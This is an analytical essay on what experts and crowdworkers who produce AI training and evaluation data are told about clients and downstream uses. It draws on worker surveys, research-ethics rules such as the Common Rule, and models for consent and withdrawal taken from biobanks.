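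Techspert, which connects companies with outside experts, says in *Can you reveal the identity of your client?* that it can reveal a client's identity unless the study is blinded. It seems to need no other exception.

Contributors must not publish test questions, so that the questions stay out of training data, but they can keep them secret while knowing who commissioned them. People trusted the FrontierMath test less after learning that OpenAI's role in it had been hidden.

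A client may also fear sabotage. The contractor who deliberately picked the worst answers while rating ChatGPT shows that this can happen. The purpose of the data may matter more here than the client's name, because people often object to the purpose. An intermediary could reduce the risk by stating the purpose early and letting people decline, though some who object will still take the job for the money.

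Often the intermediary doesn't know who will end up with the data. Appen built a catalogue of speech and text datasets that it could sell to many customers, and Mercor sells ready-made training tasks. Neither can name future buyers to a contributor, but a company that resells data can tell contributors that it does so and whether it accepts military customers.

Secret military work is the hardest case, because the customer may be unwilling to reveal even a project's general purpose. Kauffman accepts that some work has to stay secret, but proposes letting workers opt out of it by category. Platforms already ask workers which phone they own and what music they like, and use the answers to decide which tasks to show them. They could add a box for people who don't want to work on weapons or surveillance, and not show such tasks to anyone who ticked it. They would not need to identify their clients.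 This would have spared Kauffman the border crossings if GeoHIVE had categorized the task honestly. It might not have helped Fatma, whose employer believed it was supplying a civilian project.

Another motive for secrecy, which companies are unlikely to admit, is that contributors might refuse if they knew who or what the work was for. Kauffman stopped as soon as she suspected what the task was for, and Google lost employees over Maven. This motive can't justify hiding either the client or the purpose, because it means getting work from people who would not have agreed to do it.

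Confidentiality rules make it harder for workers to complain. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) argue in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* that technology companies use non-disclosure agreements to frighten data labellers and content moderators in poorer countries into silence. A rule that a client needs to protect an unreleased product can have the same effect if workers can't tell what they are still allowed to discuss.

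### What the Partnership on AI asks of developers

The best-known guidance on the treatment of data workers comes from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups. It calls their work "data enrichment", which covers labelling, cleaning data and reviewing a model's outputs. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) ask developers to do five things:

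- pay at least the local living wage
- try out each project on a small group first
- choose workers whose skills suit the task
- give clear instructions that workers have tested
- set up ways for workers to ask questions and contest rejected work

A developer could do all of this without telling workers who it is or what it will use their data for. The guidelines grew out of Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), a white paper on working conditions, and they cover how developers treat people during a project, not what happens to the data afterwards.

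Two drafts that the organisation released for comment in 2024 come a little closer. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) lists questions for developers to ask intermediaries. It covers consent only to the collection of data about the workers themselves. It also includes a question about what workers can do if they want to change projects. That could help a worker who would object to her current project on moral grounds, provided she knows enough about it.

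The other draft, Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), contains one question about purpose. Companies that have people label traumatising material would explain what this work contributes to their product. The answer would go into the company's report on its practices, where a worker might find it later. The template has no such question about satellite images, telephone calls or legal memos.

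Partnership on AI reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped develop the five guidelines and adopted them throughout the organisation. According to a Partnership on AI case study, DeepMind also began centrally reviewing the ethics of each team's plan for data enrichment. Reviewers could ask what a dataset is for and whether the workers know, though the guidelines don't require these questions. DeepMind may well tell workers more than the guidelines require.

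Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* lets DeepMind teams depart from some of the guidelines, but it requires all teams to pay workers a living wage and give them a clear way to contact the researchers with questions or concerns. Under these rules, Ismail and his friends, who had only each other to ask, could have asked the researchers, though none of the five guidelines requires the researchers to answer.

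Outside auditors have also pushed for better consent. Fairwork (2025), a project that scores companies on how they treat workers, gave Appen 4 out of 10 in December 2025, two months before the investigation of its military contracts appeared. Fairwork credited Appen with changes that included a standard consent process, meant to help workers understand "potential risks". Such a process can warn a moderator that she will see disturbing pictures, but to help someone like Ismail, it would also have to cover what customers may do with his transcripts.

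## What do contributors say they want to know and control?

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks doctors, lawyers, mathematicians or other paid experts which uses of their AI work they would accept. There is little evidence about mathematicians beyond what six FrontierMath contributors told Carina Hong. Researchers have questioned crowdworkers, authors whose books AI developers want, and online shoppers with purchase records to share. Many people in all three groups care who uses their data and why. But the researchers asked the groups very different questions, and some of the most striking percentages show less than they seem to.

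### What crowdworkers want to know

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Removing 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete left 148, although the reported percentages fit a total of 152. Workers often found it confusing to judge the sentiment of a text or give other subjective ratings. When asked what extra information would have helped, 69.1 percent chose the purpose of the question, 50.0 percent chose context, and 34.9 percent chose the platform that would use the annotations.

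The workers were explaining what would help them do the task, so their answers don't amount to a general opinion on disclosure. Someone who sorts comments into offensive and harmless will give different answers for a children's game and for a political forum, so she needs to know where the labels will be used even if she doesn't care who profits from them. Huang and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would turn down a task after learning its purpose.

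The result gives developers a selfish reason to explain their tasks, since workers who understand the purpose should produce better labels. But a developer could get that benefit by telling workers "we are helping a game filter insults" without mentioning that it also planned to resell the labels.

An older survey comes closer to downstream use. In *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2017) asked 435 Mechanical Turk workers open-ended questions about privacy. Of these workers, 14.5 percent raised the concern that people who post tasks would use workers' data for another purpose without permission. Only 2 percent said they expected to give consent before anyone used or sold their data, and 3 percent mentioned control over it.

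One American worker photographed herself doing things like smoking and sweeping for a task. Six months later, she heard that the person who had posted the task was using the photos in an art exhibit, and she "felt violated and lied to". This was clearly an unwelcome later use of her data, but a photograph of oneself is much more personal than a box drawn around a truck or a rubric about chest pain. Xia and colleagues studied information about workers, and people may feel less strongly about the labels they produce.

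Workers who distrust a request may give false or incomplete data instead of refusing. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 79.6 percent said they would answer a question untruthfully if they thought it invaded their privacy. A Venezuelan in the earlier survey deleted most of his browsing history before uploading it for a task. Developers may therefore get unreliable data if they don't explain why they want personal information.

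For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor interviewed 12 people: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They call one type of participant "the reluctant data contributor", someone whose data goes into AI without real consent. Interviews with three data workers can't establish how common this reluctance is, especially since they recruited participants partly through advocacy mailing lists.

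The paper's more useful contribution is to distinguish three levels. People are informed if they know enough to decide about taking part, they consent if they can freely agree or refuse, and they have agency if they can influence what comes out of their participation. A radiologist could know exactly what a developer plans to do with her gradings, agree to it, and still have no say when the plan changes. Most of the surveys deal with information and consent and neglect agency.

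### Worrying about the work and doing it anyway

Many data workers in the United States worry about what they are helping to build. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint study by AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 of these workers with 15 interviews. Fifty-two percent of those surveyed believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. The most common concern was AI's role in spreading disinformation (74 percent), ahead of surveillance (54 percent) and the suppression of free speech (47 percent).

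These workers were still doing the job, and their finances may explain why. Their median pay was $15 an hour, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The percentages don't show how many would refuse surveillance work if they could afford to, or how many dislike surveillance but would label the images anyway. A union's survey may also attract workers with grievances.

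The same pattern appears among better-qualified people. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025) surveyed 301 writers who had passed the selection process at Toloka, a platform where writers with relevant education and experience produce text for training AI. Eighteen percent saw AI as a significant threat to their jobs, and another 43 percent saw a potential threat but thought human expertise would remain essential.

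These writers produce training texts for a living, so they are among the best people to ask about downstream use. The published results cover how they use chatbots, how well chatbots handle their languages, and who counts as the author of a text written with AI, but not who should be allowed to use their training texts or for what purposes.

### What people do when the request is real

*Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (Berke, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compares what people say about their data with what they do. The 6,325 participants downloaded their Amazon purchase histories from 2018 onwards, then chose whether to share a version without names, addresses or payment details. The researchers paid them $1.50 for the survey whether or not they shared, and had warned them that shared data might become public.

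The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see every row of data they were about to share, and the others to see only the column names. Separately, they randomly offered some participants a bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents for sharing, showed others an appeal to help "democratize access" to data as a public good, and gave the rest neither.

Overall, 79.4 percent of people shared their data. Among those who saw only the column names and got no bonus or appeal, 76.5 percent did. A 50-cent bonus raised the rate to 83.0 percent, and the bonus plus a view of the data raised it to 88.8 percent. Across all the groups, showing people their data raised the odds of sharing by about 45 percent. The appeal made no detectable difference.

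An intermediary that fears openness will drive contributors away might find this encouraging, but the experiment can't show how people react to a use they dislike. Berke and colleagues use "transparency" to mean openness about the contents of the data, which an expert who has just written a legal memo already knows. Only the appeal mentioned a purpose, and it was one few people would mind. Nobody was told that the data would train a military system or go to a competitor.

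At the end, participants gave their opinions on who should use purchase data. Fifty-eight percent approved of researchers using it, while 50 percent opposed the US Census Bureau using it to supplement its surveys. Forty-seven percent said Amazon should not be able to sell their data, and nearly all the others would allow it only if they got part of the profit.

Since 79.4 percent shared their data and 50 percent opposed its use by the Census Bureau, at least 29 percent did both. They knew the data might become public, which would let the Bureau download it like anyone else. Their objections may still have been serious, because they could only share on the researchers' terms or not at all, and nobody offered them a version that only researchers could use. Similarly, a contributor who accepts a standard contract may still dislike part of it.

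The experiment also suggests that surveys understate how many objectors would share their data for money. Berke and colleagues asked people who had declined to share whether they would have done so for various sums. Judging by the real offers, an extra dollar would have raised the proportion who shared by 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 or 4 judging by the hypothetical answers. The design may explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it, because the hypothetical questions went to people who had just said no and may have wanted to be consistent.

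### What authors ask for

Surveys of authors produce much higher numbers. The Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* reports that 96 percent of respondents thought developers should have to get writers' consent and pay them to use their books to build AI, while 3 percent thought neither was needed. About 2,400 of the American group's members took part in late 2023. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* describes a survey of 13,574 members of a British society that collects royalties for writers. They didn't necessarily oppose training on their work, provided they gave permission (91 percent), were paid fairly (96 percent) and were credited (87 percent). Seventy-seven percent didn't know whether anyone had used their work this way.

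Part of the difference between 2 percent of crowdworkers and more than 90 percent of authors comes from how researchers asked. Xia and colleagues counted people who raised consent unprompted, whereas the authors only had to agree that they should be asked for consent, and few people would disagree with that. The subject also matters, because the authors were thinking of whole books that companies had copied without paying.

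Authors who agree that developers should ask permission would answer the request very differently. In late 2024 the MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors whether they would support licensing their books for training, and more than 850 replied. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) sorts the written answers. Half were open to licensing under certain conditions, typically payment and reliable credit, and about 10 percent were undecided. Three percent would allow any use, and another 3 percent would allow any use with credit. Those who wrote "Absolutely not!" and "HELL NO" are presumably among the remaining third or so.

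These authors had more reason than most survey respondents to think about their answers. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books* reports that AI companies had already approached the publisher, which promised to base future decisions on the authors' answers. Only one author in seven replied, though, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such an email, so the split between yes and no could easily be different among those who didn't reply. An intermediary can't respect the preferences of a group this divided by making one decision for everyone.

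Besides money and credit, writers cared about how their work would be used and who was collecting it. According to the Authors Guild, members' willingness to license their books depended largely on whether the AI company could control how people used them. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, found similar concerns in interviews with 33 North American novelists, poets, journalists and fan fiction writers. The writers cared so much about what kind of institution was collecting the data that the researchers added an unplanned question about it.

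Several of the writers would gladly have helped train a model that taught people to read or served those with little access to education. A poet said that knowing "the end result" would make opting in more attractive. A fantasy novelist would have considered agreeing if nobody could use the model to compete with her, but called this "an impossible ask" because users would lie about writing a novel. Others doubted that technology companies would keep their promises. For some, this was a reason to disengage from the subject altogether, so a lack of demands can also mean that people have given up.

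Some contributors welcomed the use of their work. One novelist who had never used a chatbot was delighted to have influenced how a machine thinks, and some writers from under-represented groups wanted their work included so that models would reflect more kinds of people.

Novelists also act on their preferences. Brown, Lamb and Byl found in *Don't train your model on my novel* that a sizeable minority of recent books carry a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but they are a sign that authors care about the matter outside surveys too. Because a statement costs nothing to print, though, it is weaker evidence of how much someone cares than a lawyer giving up her fee by refusing to write training data.

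Only some of what authors say applies to paid experts. Much of the authors' anger is about companies taking books that people wrote for human readers, whereas an expert who writes a problem for an AI company has agreed to sell it and knows it is for AI. But she may share the novelist's fear of competition and the poet's wish to know the end result. She may also have more bargaining power. Writers told Gero and colleagues that one book is a drop in the ocean, and one didn't want "a check for 23 cents", but a company would find it much harder to ignore a specialist who writes 20 of the 300 problems in a benchmark.

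### Experts who trained a chatbot for their own university

The closest study of paid specialists, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), followed a team at a private American university for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise university teachers. The team paid 18 experts by the hour to hold written conversations with a program that played a teacher in need of advice. Experts also helped write the criteria that another AI model would use to judge the chatbot's answers.

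Interviewees said they would have been less comfortable giving their expertise to a commercial project. They trusted this one because colleagues were running it and the university would benefit. One joked uneasily about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a machine that might take her job. Another, who called herself an AI skeptic, was glad the team had included her.

These experts trusted the university, but that trust may not have covered every use it could make of their work. If the university later sold the chatbot to a company, the main reason they gave for being comfortable would no longer apply, but their words would still be in the data. Some FrontierMath contributors were similarly surprised after giving their problems to Epoch.

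The project also shows how quickly the use of a dataset can change. The team had meant to use the conversations for training and evaluation, but the experts produced only about 130, too few to train on. So the team generated 1,000 artificial conversations modelled on the real ones and trained the chatbot on those. A promise to use an expert's own conversations only for evaluation would not have ruled out training on artificial ones modelled on them.

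Several experts struggled to keep track of what they were doing when they wrote criteria for an AI judge. Szymanski and colleagues warn that experts could contribute knowledge without fully approving of its use. They recommend that consent forms state whether contributions are for training, evaluation or deployment, and suggest agreements that limit use to research or to one organisation. Experts should also review artificial examples that replace their own work, which would give them some of the agency that Ajmani and colleagues rank highest.

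These are sensible proposals, but the evidence that experts want them is weak. The paper quotes only five of the consultants, all from one university. The interviewer had joined the development team, so the consultants may have been polite. Anyone who strongly objected to the chatbot probably didn't take part.

### Who can afford to refuse

Because crowdwork pays little, it is hard to infer what workers want from what they accept. One worker told Xia and colleagues that he had uploaded a picture of his health insurance card, which he considered very sensitive, because the task paid $25. Established professionals can also face pressure. In a survey by the Australian Society of Authors, some authors and illustrators said their publishers had pushed them to opt in to an AI licensing deal.

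A surgeon who earns a good living at her hospital can turn down an assignment more easily than a worker on $15 an hour, so her choices are better evidence of her preferences. If workers on $15 an hour accept surveillance tasks, it doesn't follow that surgeons would. Refusals are more informative, because a crowdworker who gives up a task she needs, as Kauffman did with the border crossings, must object quite strongly. An expert with the same objection could act on it more easily. But many experts, like the former marketer who worked for Mercor, can't turn down work as easily as the surgeon can.

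Self-selection distorts the evidence in both directions. Surveys of authors probably attract those who are angry. Surveys of people who currently do data work miss everyone who refused it or quit on principle, so they may undercount objectors. An intermediary that polls its own active experts would have the same problem.

Of the findings about crowdworkers, the wish to know a task's purpose is the most likely to apply to experts, because they also need this information to do good work. A pharmacist would write a different rubric for a chatbot that advises patients than for one that advises nurses. There is no similar reason to expect the percentages on surveillance or job loss to apply to experts, and no study shows how many experts would give up paid work over either.

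An intermediary could find out by experiment. If it had several real projects that needed the same kind of legal work, some for testing AI and some for training it, with different types of customer, it could offer each lawyer one at random. It would state the use truthfully, vary the pay, and record who accepts. This would show how many lawyers refuse each use at any price and how much more the others want for it. The intermediary should also invite lawyers who have left the platform. Mercor has millions of experts in its network and could easily run such a trial, though it might prefer not to publish the results.

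## Do the consent rules of human-subjects research apply?

A US university that wanted to run such a trial, offering lawyers different projects to see which ones they refuse, would first have to submit its plan to an ethics board because it would be studying the lawyers. If it paid the same lawyers to write questions for a benchmark, it might not need anyone's approval. The rules that require this review also require researchers to explain a study's purpose before anyone joins it. They don't cover most experts who make data for AI, but researchers working under them have decades of experience asking people to agree to uses that nobody can foresee.

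### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

In 1974 the US Congress set up a commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. Past abuses included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men so that they could keep observing untreated syphilis. The commission's Belmont Report, which the US health department (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

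Consent follows from respect for persons. The commission saw it as disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgement, unless there is a compelling reason. It also thought that volunteers might want to know more than patients do, since patients need the treatment and volunteers don't need to take part. Researchers may conceal part of a study if it can't work otherwise, but not for convenience, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. If Appen's Somali transcribers had been research participants, the company would have had to tell them the truth if they asked what the recordings were for.

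HHS still bases its regulations on these principles. The Environmental Protection Agency and 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared policy in 1991, according to *§ 26.1102 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations. This policy, called the Common Rule, binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, so it doesn't usually apply to a private intermediary such as Mercor. Even at a university, it covers only research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Building a better chatbot to sell may not count as research under that definition.

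The research must also involve a human subject, a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information. The researcher can get this information through an intervention, such as giving someone a drug, or an interaction, such as a survey, and must then use, study or analyse it. Working with identifiable private information also counts, even if the researcher never meets the person. A study with human subjects has to go to an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee of a university or hospital.

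Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the researcher must then explain the study's purposes, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and expected benefits, the confidentiality of participants' records, and whom to ask for more information. Participants can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty. The consent form has to begin with the main reasons for and against taking part, and it can't make anyone sign away legal rights. The sponsor's name isn't on the list, so even if FrontierMath's contributors had been human subjects, these requirements wouldn't have obliged Epoch to name OpenAI.

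A more general requirement might have done so. Researchers must give people the information "a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. The regulation doesn't specify what information that is. In Relias Media's *Meaningful informed consent tells people what they want to know*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser suggests asking people who have been in a study what they wish they had known. The six mathematicians who spoke to Carina Hong have given one answer, which is who gets exclusive access to the work.

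When a study collects identifiable private information, the researcher must tell participants either that the team may remove their names and then use or share the data for other research without asking again, or that nobody will use the data for future studies. Participants learn what may happen to their data but have little control over it, because the researcher decides which statement to make.

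The other provision is broad consent, in which a person agrees once to future research uses that haven't been specified yet. The Common Rule permits this for storing and reusing identifiable information and biological samples. The researcher has to describe the types of research, the kinds of institutions that might do it and how long they may keep the material, which can be forever. If participants won't hear about individual studies, the researcher must tell them so and warn them that they might have refused some of those studies. An intermediary that resells data could copy that warning almost word for word. If someone declines broad consent, an IRB can't later waive the need for their consent.

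### Information about workers and information from them

Language technology researchers have rarely reported asking an IRB about crowdworkers. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) found 703 papers that used crowdsourcing at the field's top conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them mentioned IRB review or exemption. The other teams may have sought review without reporting it, or may not have needed it. The paper suggests that all these crowdworkers are human subjects. If so, hundreds of teams may have skipped a required step.

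Kaushik, Lipton and London disagree in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. They accept that some crowdworkers clearly are human subjects. In one study, researchers asked each worker for seven truths and seven plausible lies, then analysed how deception varied with age and gender, which is information about the workers. But in the most common kind of project, workers label data for training a model. They might mark the nouns and verbs in a text, for example, which produces information about the text rather than about themselves.

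Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers often label small datasets themselves and hire crowdworkers for larger ones. They argue that the same task should fall into the same category whoever does it, so either both groups are human subjects or neither is. A researcher who labels nouns is not experimenting on herself, and if supplying information to a research project were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory assistant would be one. They conclude that these crowdworkers are extra research staff.

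Institutional review boards disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Whittier College tells its researchers that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count, because the questions are about menus, not people. Loyola University counts any interview or survey whose results the researcher will publish.

The symmetry argument is convincing as a reading of the word "about", but less so as a reason to tell workers little. A researcher who labels her own data knows what the project is for and chose to work on it, so if crowdworkers are part of the team, they have a good claim to know what the team is doing. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people outside the research rules can also face risks, and want labour and workplace rules to protect them. Whether experts are owed an explanation on other grounds is a separate question.

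### Three expert tasks

The easiest case is a contributor who writes a mathematics problem. The problem is information about mathematics, and a mathematician on the research team could have written it, so the contributor is not a human subject. She would become one if the team studied whether younger mathematicians write harder problems.

Ranking chatbot answers may or may not make someone a human subject, depending on what the developer wants to learn. A pharmacist who picks the answer with the correct dose provides information about medicine. If the developer wants to know which answers people enjoy reading, her choice provides information about her taste, and the developer treats her as a sample of its users. One test is to imagine a member of the research team doing the ranking. If that would make the result useless, because the study isn't about the team's taste, the people who do the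 ranking are probably human subjects.

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, used people's rankings of translations first to choose a tool and then as a finding. To choose between five methods of translating novels by machine, six people, five of whom wrote the paper, picked their favourite from anonymous translations. The team then paid 15 avid readers to compare the winning method with human translators on other books. Two readers judged each of 386 short passages, and they preferred the human version in 522 of the 772 comparisons. The team also analysed whether readers who often used AI were better at spotting it, which is plainly information about the readers. The two groups did similar work, so whether the consent rules apply depends on what the researchers will do with the answers as well as on the task.

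An expert who serves as a baseline takes the same test as a model so that researchers can compare their scores. She is nearly always a human subject, because the researchers want to know how well people like her perform. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had more than 50 people take *LOKI*, a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, sound and text, and rated each question's difficulty by how many people got it right. If the researchers only wanted to check their answer key, the same answers would be information about the questions rather than about the people who gave them. A mathematician could therefore be a staff member when she writes problems and a human subject when she attempts her colleagues' problems.

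An expert may gain little from being classed as a human subject. Studies that only ask adults for harmless written answers, with their agreement, can often qualify as exempt. Exempt studies don't have to follow the full list of consent requirements, though the researcher still has to apply to the IRB.

### A loophole between two studies

Kaushik and colleagues show how research on people can go unreviewed when a team's plans for data change after collection. Several teams collected questions and answers from crowdworkers and released them with a code number in place of each worker's name. Other researchers later used these datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. These researchers had never interacted with the workers and did not have their names, so they may not have needed review by an institutional review board (IRB). The original teams would have needed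 review to run the same analysis.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition of a human subject, after "uses, studies, analyzes". A team that planned to publish data which others could use to study the workers would then need approval before collecting it. The change wouldn't stop a single team from splitting its project in two, analysing only the labels at first and the workers later, after removing their names. To prevent this, they suggest that IRBs review a series of related studies together. Researchers often think of new questions only after they see the data, so they would have to keep going back to the IRB.

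These repairs would protect crowdworkers from unreviewed research on their habits or abilities. They wouldn't help a mathematician who objects to a military customer, because releasing a math problem she wrote doesn't turn it into information about her.

### What published consent texts allow

The consent form that Ferstler and colleagues gave their readers is better than most of what intermediaries tell experts. It explained that the study would examine whether AI can translate literature as well as humans, named the funder, described each step and stated that the pay was $110. Readers could withdraw within two weeks of signing, and the researchers would then destroy their data.

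The terms for later use are much looser. The form limits the data to research but allows the team to share it without names for "future, unspecified use", including on open servers. The team has released about 7,200 highlighted passages that readers marked as good or poor, along with some 2,000 ratings and preferences. Such data could help someone train a better translation system, a possibility the form does not mention. A reader who works as a translator might gladly show where machines fail but not want to help fix them.

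Ye and colleagues told the annotators who marked flaws in AI-generated images and videos that their labels might be used in academic and scientific work, including AI development. Annotators could leave the project at any time without penalty. The published terms leave open whether those who leave can withdraw their labels, and whether a company may train a product on the labels. The team does ask anyone who wants the dataset to submit a request, which it can refuse.

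Ivanova and colleagues treated opening the survey as consent when they surveyed the 301 writers on Toloka. They explained the study's purpose, and participants agreed to anonymous publication of their answers. But they did not seek ethics approval, reasoning that the survey was an ordinary paid task under the platform's user agreement, which writers accept when they register. Those terms let Toloka use data from its service "for any lawful purpose".

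The writers were human subjects by Kaushik and colleagues' test, since the survey asked about their age, education, habits and fears. The Common Rule doesn't automatically bind a study by a platform and researchers in Germany, so this doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. But the terms of service are a poor substitute for broad consent. Someone who clicks "I Agree" to find work hasn't been told what types of research might follow, or warned that she might object to some of it. The explanation that came with the survey did more to make consent informed than the terms of service the paper relies on.

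### The Havasupai and objections to a purpose

Experts may soon have the same dispute over their data that blood donors have already had over their samples. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. Many donors believed the blood was for diabetes research, though the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 at a doctoral presentation at the university.

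The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and to return the remaining blood, as Harmon (2010) reported in *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*. The lead researcher maintained that the consent form covered the work. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether she was right.

Some of this research could have hurt the Havasupai, since a finding about inbreeding or schizophrenia can stigmatise a whole community. The migration research made nobody ill and exposed no one's medical records, but it supported the view that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia. The Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon, and they objected to helping with a project that contradicted their beliefs.

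Bioethicists call this a non-welfare interest, meaning an interest in what one contributes to, apart from any effect on one's health, money or privacy. A physician who doesn't want her chest-pain case to train a military model has the same kind of interest. Her case is less personal than her blood, but she put skill and judgement into it, and she can object even if it reveals nothing about her. Research rules deal poorly with such objections, because once a researcher removes the names from a sample or dataset, later studies of it may not count as involving a human subject.

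In *Moral Concerns and the Willingness to Donate to a Research Biobank* (2015), Tomlinson, De Vries and colleagues measured how common these objections are. A biobank stores samples and health data for many future studies. Of about 1,600 American adults, 68 percent said they would donate under a single agreement that covered all later research. The team then asked whether they would still agree if researchers might use the samples for purposes such as developing safer abortion methods or products that companies could patent. Willingness fell, so some people who accept broad consent are not thinking of the uses they dislike when they agree.

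The survey was hypothetical, and mentioning abortion draws attention to a use that most biobank research doesn't involve. But an expert who signs an intermediary's standard contract is in a similar position, because "improving AI models" sounds harmless until they learn who the customers are.

### Four ways to ask for consent

Biobanks have tried or proposed four main ways of asking people to consent to future research. These differ in how much work they require, how easily the biobank can reuse the material, and what happens when someone changes their mind.

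| Model | What people agree to | Burden | Flexibility | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described project | A new request for every reuse | Low | Simple, because there is one known user |
| Tiered | The categories they tick | A longer form, and records of each person's choices | Reuse within those categories | Possible for one category at a time |
| Broad | A wide range of future research | One form | High | Often all or nothing, and people may not hear of uses they dislike |
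| Dynamic | Choices they can change in an online account | Repeated messages, and a system to run | High if people keep answering | Possible at any time for future uses |

Surveys suggest that many people would accept broad consent. In *A systematic literature review of individuals' perspectives on broad consent and data sharing in the United States*, Garrison, Sathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed 48 American studies and found that people often preferred broad consent to tiered or specific consent, particularly when it was the only option offered. People were less willing to share data if drug companies would have access. In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 13,000 patients, each randomly assigned to read about either broad or tiered consent. About two-thirds said they would join the biobank, whichever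 version they read. However, only 16 percent of the people invited responded, and respondents did not have to give a sample.

An experiment with real decisions gives a better reason to offer choices. In *To Share or Not to Share*, McGuire, Oliver and colleagues (2011) randomly gave 323 people who were joining genome studies one of three consent forms. One made public release of their genetic data a condition of joining, another let them accept or refuse release, and a third, tiered form added the option of a restricted-access database. At first, 83.9 percent agreed to public release. After the researchers explained all the options to everyone and let them change their minds, 53.1 percent chose public release, 33.1 percent restricted access and 13.7 percent no sharing.

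Part of the drop occurred because a third of the participants were first given a form with no alternative. Only one person turned down a genome study because of concerns about data sharing, so an organisation that offers only one option may recruit almost everyone and still misjudge what they want.

Tiered consent looks like the best model for expert data. An intermediary could let each contributor consent separately to testing, training, resale and public release, and exclude types of customer such as armed forces. It already has to record who made each task in order to pay them. The main drawback is that it would have fewer tasks to sell to some buyers, and it would have to pass the contributor's choices on with every copy.

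Specific consent suits a commission for one known customer, such as the 300 mathematics problems OpenAI commissioned. Asking 60 mathematicians again before a new use would not be hard. Asking before every new use would be unmanageable for a catalogue of 50,000 tasks with many buyers, and contributors would soon stop reading the requests. Broad consent could work for such a catalogue if the intermediary listed both the uses it allows and the uses it rules out.

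*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) proposes an online account through which research participants receive news of studies and adjust their permissions. Intermediaries could adopt this more easily than biobanks, because their contributors already log in to find work and collect pay. But many contributors leave after a few weeks, so the intermediary needs a rule for people who don't reply. If it treats silence as agreement, people who have stopped reading its messages will be counted as consenting to everything. It would be fairer to keep to the last permission each person gave, though the intermediary would then lose some sales that contributors wouldn't have minded.

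### Withdrawal after training

UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about half a million people, lets them choose how fully to withdraw. They can ask it to stop contacting them, to also stop collecting their health records, or to stop all further use of their data. In the last case, it tells researchers to leave their data out of new analyses, but it can't remove the data from results already published.

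An intermediary could do the same for a task it has not yet sold, and a benchmark's makers can delete a question. Deleting questions makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, so the makers might allow withdrawals only when they release a new version. If the benchmark is public, other people will still have copies of the deleted questions.

Training is harder to reverse than publication because a trained model keeps using what it learned from the data, while a published average involves no further use of a participant's data. The developer could retrain the model without the contributor's work, but for a large model this would cost far more than the work was worth. Developers also use the outputs of one model to train the next, so a rubric can still influence new models after the first model trained on it is retired. Even under European law, which lets people withdraw consent to the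 use of their personal data at any time, withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

A developer can still offer useful withdrawal options that depend on the stage. Before training begins, it can remove the work entirely. Afterwards, it can keep the work out of new training runs and stop passing it on, while the existing model stays in service. The two-week limit in Ferstler and colleagues' form is a sensible precedent because readers knew in advance when withdrawal would stop being possible. Contributors to a training set similarly need to know the date the developer will start training.

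## What does an expert deserve to know before agreeing to contribute?

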